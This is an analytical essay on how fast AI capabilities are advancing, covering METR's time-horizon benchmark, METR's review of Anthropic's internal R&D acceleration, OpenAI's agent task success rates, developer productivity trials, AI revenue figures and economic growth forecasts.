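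Commenters on the post also saw signs of a slowdown in the 80% horizon. It had risen quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope, with Claude Opus 4.6 close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Some commenters suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates, and Megan Kinniment of METR shared that suspicion. The UK institute later estimated that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, which is slower than every 89 days but still much faster than every seven months.

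The results from later in 2026 are evidence against an early slowdown. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours after the March correction. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from there, GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, would have reached about 12 hours. Doubling every 3.5 months would have given about 31. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives about 24 and 47 hours. In both cases, Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is closer to the prediction from the faster doubling.

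This comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks in between and the figure for Astra is second-hand. Progress could still return to its old pace in 2027, as predicted. But that prediction assumes that nothing else will speed up as the gains from expanding RL fade, and OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026. Those gains could therefore run out when predicted without slowing the overall trend.

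## Measurements from inside the AI companies

METR's public test uses tasks written for the test and models that anyone can buy. AI companies can see more because they have models newer than the ones they sell, and records of what happens when staff give those models real research to do. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released some of this information.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

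METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage listing what METR saw, including metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

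METR's main result is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

| Figure | How METR reached it |
|---|---|
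| 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, divided by the earlier growth |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for that ratio |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The ratio under alternative choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The ratio when other developers' models are included |
| About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | A judgement about Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks, using the index and other evidence |
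| About 80% | A guess at how much of the current acceleration comes from AI |

The confidence interval covers chance variation if METR's main method is right. Changing the method produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and at the lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

A ratio like this is sensitive to errors near the dividing date. Suppose the index rose 30 points in the two years to October 2025 and 28.5 points in the following year. The annual rate then rose from 15 to 28.5 points, a ratio of 1.9. If the scores around October 2025 were all three points too low, the true gains were 33 and 25.5 points, and the ratio falls to 1.55. Three points is about the usual uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index. An error in one model's score would matter much less, because METR's fit used many models.

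Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case its ratio of 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores the misleading ones. Naam gives a third explanation, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. If he is right, the 1.9 is real but is weak evidence about the pace of the whole field.

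The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR later got a higher number because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. Outsiders can't easily test that, since METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models.

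The index covers only work that a program or a language model can grade, and METR says progress on messier work may be slower. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make almost any later pace look fast. Epoch AI's index shows a similar pause after GPT-4.

Few people expected a result this high. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result upward.

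### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and might help its competitors go faster.

Readers can therefore examine the argument from the index, but not the evidence that METR considered stronger. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the full version, notes that the missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continued acceleration. Mowshowitz says the analysis of bottlenecks that could stop the acceleration is also missing.

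Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. NDTV reports that METR's team disagreed among themselves about parts of the assessment.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said revealing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how it measured up to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when stronger models need stronger safeguards. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible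 for a company that expects to double its pace soon.

Redaction had already changed what the public heard once. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. These statements can all be true, but the public wording made the speedup sound much further from two than 1.97 is.

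Anthropic uses a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning threshold. According to Cotra, the company meets it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the change. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. There is room for doubt because the threshold is based on the fastest earlier rate, and a rate 1.9 times that of an unusually slow period could be less than twice the fastest one.

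### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share of it has grown since. Its guess for October 2026 is 80%. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without that help the company would still have been improving them about 18% faster.

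Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates of their own productivity gains. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and wording, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

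Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead research at the company by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

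If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, AI would have to speed up the remaining work too. METR's interviews suggest that it does, since staff said that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

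OpenAI's accounts, published on 6 September and 18 November 2026, are more open than Anthropic's about everyday research. They cover AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task, and focus mostly on Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its research staff. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 of agent time over 250 working days. Heavy use doesn't prove that the work is good, so OpenAI also estimated how often agents completed tasks without human help.

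| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied a great deal with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and Infobae report these success rates, some for broad categories and others for particular jobs:

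| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

This pattern doesn't simply follow what a computer can check. Programmers can test serving code automatically, yet agents did worst at it.

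Part of the improvement since March may come from how researchers chose tasks. OpenAI warns that they changed which tasks they gave to agents, Infobae reports. The success rate would rise even without any gain in ability if researchers learned to avoid the agents' weak points, but it would understate the gain if they began handing over harder work of the same length. Two other weaknesses are that, in the September account, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

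OpenAI also said in the September account that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The agents could sometimes do an intern's work, but they finished a day's assignment alone only a third of the time.

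People also still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

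OpenAI's version of the capability index had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The ratio is about 1.17, far below Anthropic's 1.9. The two rates cover different periods and use slightly different indexes, and an average over more than a year could hide a faster pace in the last few months. Even so, OpenAI's agents were doing several times as much work as its staff without a comparable jump in its models' measured capability.

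A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization suggests why. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep their agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply labour by about 1.7. This estimate is rough and comes from a hypothetical question, but it is far below 12. The question is also better than asking people how much faster they feel, because it requires them to weigh the agents against something they value.

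### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses the success rates to argue that famous charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that agents can complete tasks up to about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Google DeepMind published a chart like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

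He compares these lengths with the ones METR's chart predicts. METR hasn't published horizons for many recent models, so he uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies predicted horizons of about nine and six hours, respectively.

Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and because software tools fail for reasons unrelated to the model. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment changes little. We can test that by fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two published success rates for March and October, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. The table leaves out a certain share of the tasks, which we assume no agent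 could have completed.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time | Benchmark prediction ÷ October horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months | 32 |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 20 |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 12 |

The unadjusted curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which happens to match Naam's adjusted figure. His figure before adjustment was lower, probably because he also used OpenAI's results on shorter tasks, which would measure an 80% horizon more directly. The calculation here has to extend the curve well below two hours, so the exact number of minutes is unreliable.

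The sensitivity is more informative. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%, and ordinary noise in the tasks can be mistaken for weakness in the model. Naam's claim about the level holds, since a twelvefold gap is still large. Part of the remaining gap could come from METR's testers being new to the material. The highest estimate Naam mentions is that they take ten times as long as employees would, which would nearly close a twelvefold gap but not his larger original ones.

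Naam's second claim, that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the forecasts, is weaker. By the rule of thumb, OpenAI's rate of 16.4 index points a year implies a doubling every 3.7 months. Growth is slower than that in every row of the table, as Naam says, but the doubling time ranges from six to 18 months depending on what share of the tasks is impossible, a figure nobody has published. The 50% horizon is a steadier measure. On the unadjusted curve, it rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is slower than the benchmark trend but still fast.

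Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean a model can do a week of research. It is much less useful for deciding whether progress is slowing.

### Spending as an explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano say that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration. Naam notes that their analysis doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI.

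METR confidently ruled out only one input, faster growth in training compute. It also looked at headcount and the use of AI, but its reasoning about the causes is mostly hidden, so readers can't see how it weighed those two factors.

The two explanations also overlap. Suppose a company adds $600,000 of agent time a year for each researcher and its models then improve faster. An economist who adds up the company's budget could attribute the gain to spending, while METR could attribute it to AI, and both would be describing the same purchase. Separating the two explanations would require estimating what the company would have achieved by spending the money on people or experiments instead. Cotra thinks no amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

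If the acceleration depends on spending that rises faster every year, it will fade when budgets stop rising so fast. But it could continue on a steady budget if better models get more done per dollar of agent time.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes four to nine times the research labour. She assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast, and gives labour and experiments equal weight. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because faster progress has been using up the easier ideas for several months.

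She describes the result as a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve less than this, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

The chain magnifies any error in its starting point. The next table uses METR's 80% guess, keeps the equal weights and assumes that compute and methods contributed equally to progress beforehand. It leaves out the last step, which accounts for harder ideas.

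| Overall pace | Part of the pace due to AI | Improvement in methods | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 1.5× | 2× |
| 1.4× | 1.32× | 1.6× | 3× |
| 1.9× | 1.72× | 2.4× | 6× |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.2× | 18× |

METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the labour uplift could plausibly be anywhere from two to 18 times. Cotra calls her tenfold figure very uncertain. She notes that it agrees well with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but so wide a range is consistent with many answers, and METR gave the staff polls almost no weight. The same reasoning fits OpenAI's figures, perhaps by luck. A labour uplift of 1.7 times would make methods improve about 1.3 times as fast and raise the overall pace by about 15%, close to the 17% by which OpenAI's index outpaced Epoch AI's.

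She expects better models to speed up researchers further, so that they build even better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds this way, she writes, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Both call the extrapolation naive, and it depends on the feedback being strong enough to sustain itself.

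### When feedback sustains itself

METR's Tom Cunningham and other economists have modelled this feedback. The condition in the simplest models is a race between two effects. Each time researchers double the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can do more research. But the next doubling is harder to find. If research capacity grows by a factor s with each doubling, and the effort needed for the next one grows by a factor d, then

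time for the next doubling = (d / s) × time for the last one

Progress speeds up by itself if s is greater than d, and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times the effort of the one before, and AI already does nearly all the research labour. The outcome then depends on how much labour each doubling adds and whether experiments hold it back:

| Growth in AI labour per doubling | Role of experiments | Growth in research capacity (s) | Time for next doubling |
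|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | None needed | 2× | 0.75 of the last |
| 2× | As important as labour, with fixed compute | 1.41× | 1.06 of the last |
| 4× | As important as labour, with fixed compute | 2× | 0.75 of the last |

If the first doubling took six months, all later doublings would fit into two years in the first and third cases, until progress reached some physical limit. In the second case, progress slows slightly with each doubling, even though AI does the research.

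Cotra's assumption of equal weights is why a doubled pace implies such a large uplift to labour today. It also means that doubling labour again would speed up the discovery of new methods by only 41%. For the acceleration to compound, each improvement in AI would have to add much more labour than the last improvement in efficiency alone would suggest. That could happen while agents are taking over new kinds of work, as OpenAI's success rates indicate they are, but it would be harder once agents did nearly everything.

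The assumption about experiments is hard to check from outside. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so it is unclear from the count what extra labour alone would have achieved. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks.

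## Productivity experiments, adoption and revenue

Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those estimates almost no weight. METR had good reason to be wary, because developers in an experiment it ran in early 2025 thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

### How AI changed developers' working time

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor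 with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows:

| Source | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Earlier field studies found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. The trial avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the coin flip.

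Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned against applying the result to other work or to later models because many of the causes were specific to experts working on large projects they already knew. The result is now mainly of historical interest because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with about a working week for the best models of late 2026.

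METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Because both intervals include increases in time, neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which it wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Recording time had also become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

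A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves five minutes on seven of them and an hour on the other three, an average saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of only 5%. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes doing something similar, so the 2025 result may also be somewhat too pessimistic.

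METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they valued it, but they had also valued it in the first trial, when it was slowing them down.

### What people's own estimates can tell us

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but may have gained little if the project didn't need a dashboard.

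The first trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount the threefold figure. For work that would have taken 100 minutes unaided, developers using AI took 119 minutes but thought they had taken 80, so the actual time was about 1.5 times their estimate. If people still misjudge their time by the same proportion, a threefold speed-up is really about twofold. If they instead underestimate by 39 minutes for every 100 minutes of unaided work, it is about 1.4-fold. Nobody has measured the error for today's tools, so both methods of correction are guesses.

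Inaccurate estimates could still reveal a trend if the error stayed constant. Respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's cold emails had a response rate of only about 2%. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

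### More code, slightly more software

Observational studies can follow many more developers than trials can, but it is harder to tell from them what caused a change. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

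A bottleneck can produce this pattern. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work: 36 writing code and 64 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours fall to about 13 and the total to 77, so the team can publish 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56%.

The increase would be even smaller if coders couldn't help with reviewing, because finished code would pile up waiting for a reviewer. Downloads may depend on another bottleneck, since users have limited time to try new software. The extra releases may also be less useful than the ones developers would have made anyway.

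Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. In the third quarter of 2026, its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue per employee rose less than fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The periods differ and revenue depends on much besides code, but the 45-fold increase in code does not measure a gain in productivity.

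Bottlenecks can also make output speed up without an acceleration in capability. If later models halve the remaining 64 hours in the example, the total falls to 45 hours and the team publishes 2.2 times as many releases as at the start. The first improvement in AI added 30% to output and the next would add another 71%, only because it would affect the larger part of the job.

### Adoption and company profits

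The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census question, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is evidence against a broad rise in profits, although gains may have grown at the firms that already had some.

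Counts of adopters also don't measure how much each one uses AI. Nearly 12,000 organizations spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. *Anthropic's S-1*, by OnlyCFO, notes that the company reported net revenue retention of 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. AI revenue can therefore grow very quickly while the share of firms using AI rises slowly.

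### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company listed its shares, provides much better figures than earlier leaks and announcements. Auditors check the annual accounts in such a filing, but usually not the part-year accounts. The table combines figures from the filing, as reported by Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and Hindustan Times, with third-quarter results from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

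| Period | Revenue | Growth on previous period | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | – | −$0.6 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | 9.4× | −$3.0 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 11.9× | −$8.1 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.5× | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5× | −$0.6 billion |

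Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. But $94.3 billion of it came from financing agreements, mainly notes that investors could convert into shares, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and under accounting rules the company records that increase as a loss.

OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.1 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic spent about $1.03.

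Most headlines before the filing used run rate, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026. The company had booked only $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but its second-quarter revenue works out at $46 billion a year, so the run rate wasn't necessarily misleading. Still, using a run rate means assuming that customers will keep spending at the latest pace, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that companies define it differently, and that some use recent orders instead of revenue.

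Accounting methods also complicate comparisons between the two companies. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) says that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its sales look larger than those of companies that report net. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 under gross accounting and $80 under net accounting. The method affects a company's growth rate much less, as long as the company doesn't switch methods.

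### Did revenue growth speed up?

In spring 2026 Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up that pace once it had little market share left to take.

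Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest it could not sustain its earlier growth rate. Its revenue grew 47% in the quarter, which compounds to a little under fivefold a year and is much closer to OpenAI's pace. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition and users' dislike of some Claude models, and expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter.

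OpenAI expects $35 billion in revenue for 2026. Anthropic will take in $50 billion to $58 billion for the year if its quarterly revenue grows by between zero and another 47% in the fourth quarter. The two companies' combined revenue would then be 4.8 to 5.3 times that of 2025. This is slightly above the growth Todd found for 2025 and well below the eightfold rate of the spring, although his figures may include other companies and rely on run rates. Revenue is therefore evidence that demand is growing very fast, but that its growth sped up only slightly, if at all, over the whole year.

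The spring rise in chip rental prices that Todd had noticed did not last either. By December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. The rise now looks more like the result of a temporary shortage than the start of a trend, though newer chips also push down the price of older ones.

### Is AI paying its way?

The Stanford AI100 panel concluded in November that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel thinks the benefits don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, even though investment in data centres and chips has surpassed that of earlier booms.

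The panel is right so far about the investment as a whole. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10% annual return, the 2026 spending must bring in about $166 billion a year after running costs. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion in revenue, or $108 billion at an annual rate, before costs. The cloud companies also have other customers and their own AI products, but they plan to keep building.

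The panel's verdict fits Anthropic less well, because the company roughly broke even on its operations while paying to develop new models. It can't easily cut that spending, because older models bring in little revenue. OnlyCFO notes that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

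Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than it can get out of some of those contracts. Five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, and many could cut their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). OpenAI is betting even more heavily on growth, and expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while tripling its revenue to $105 billion.

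The lack of an effect in macroeconomic data is weak evidence about what AI can do. The two companies' revenue equals about a third of 1% of annual US output. Even if all their customers were American and gained three dollars for every dollar they paid, the total benefit would be about 1% of output. Economists would struggle to separate an effect of that size from ordinary changes in growth.

Because adoption is slow, economic data is a better guide to the minimum that AI can do than to the maximum. Customers who keep paying for a model after trying it probably find it useful. If a firm doesn't use AI, the model may be unable to do the work, or the firm may not have reorganized the work, trained its staff or settled who is liable for mistakes. Customers' rapid switch to new models is more informative, because it suggests that they notice improvements in capability and not just in test scores.

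### Could AI bring double-digit growth?

The US economy has recently grown by about 2% a year, which doubles output in 35 years. At 10% a year, output would double in just over seven years.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. He took the savings from experiments with early chatbots, so the estimate is probably too low for current systems. But even if AI affected three times as much work and the average saving doubled, the gain would still be about 4% over the decade.

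Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over a decade. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and that the prospectus calls this estimate probably too low. If that impact counts as output and the annual amount rises by the same sum each year from 2026, it reaches about $6.4 trillion in 2031, which is about 5% of today's world economy, or less than one extra percentage point of growth a year.

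*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is about the economic effects of AI that could do nearly any job. Human workers take about twenty years to raise and educate, but companies could add AI workers as fast as they could build chips. The output of those workers would pay for more chips, and so for more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu found it plausible that this would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted.

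These forecasts differ mainly in how much work they assume AI can take over. Suppose AI does some share of all work at almost no cost, people move to the remaining work, and the economy needs both kinds in fixed proportions. Then if AI takes over half the work, output doubles. The table shows the share of work AI would have to take over to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year.

| Years of 10% growth | Extra output by the end | Share of work AI must take over |
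|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5× | 31% |
| 10 | 2.1× | 53% |
| 20 | 4.5× | 78% |

One year of double-digit growth would therefore be much easier to achieve than twenty years of it. Much of the remaining work would be physical, such as construction and nursing, so sustaining that growth would also require capable robots. The Census figures don't measure how close the economy is to these shares, because a firm counts as a user whether AI does half its work or only drafts its emails.

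## Past predictions about AI that came true late, early or not at all

It is too early to say who is right about AI and economic growth, but many older predictions about AI have reached their deadlines. Sceptics cite the predictions that failed as a reason to doubt that AGI is near. The best-known failures date from the 1950s and 1960s, and people often repeat them without context.

### The Dartmouth proposal and four predictions for 1967

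McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) requested funding for ten people to study artificial intelligence for two months. Their request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the field its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but they forecast only "a significant advance" during the project on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. They gave no date for a machine as capable as a person.

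They accepted that computers might be too slow, but wrongly thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, did about 16,000 additions a second. At that speed, the arithmetic used to train GPT-4 would have taken about 40 trillion years.

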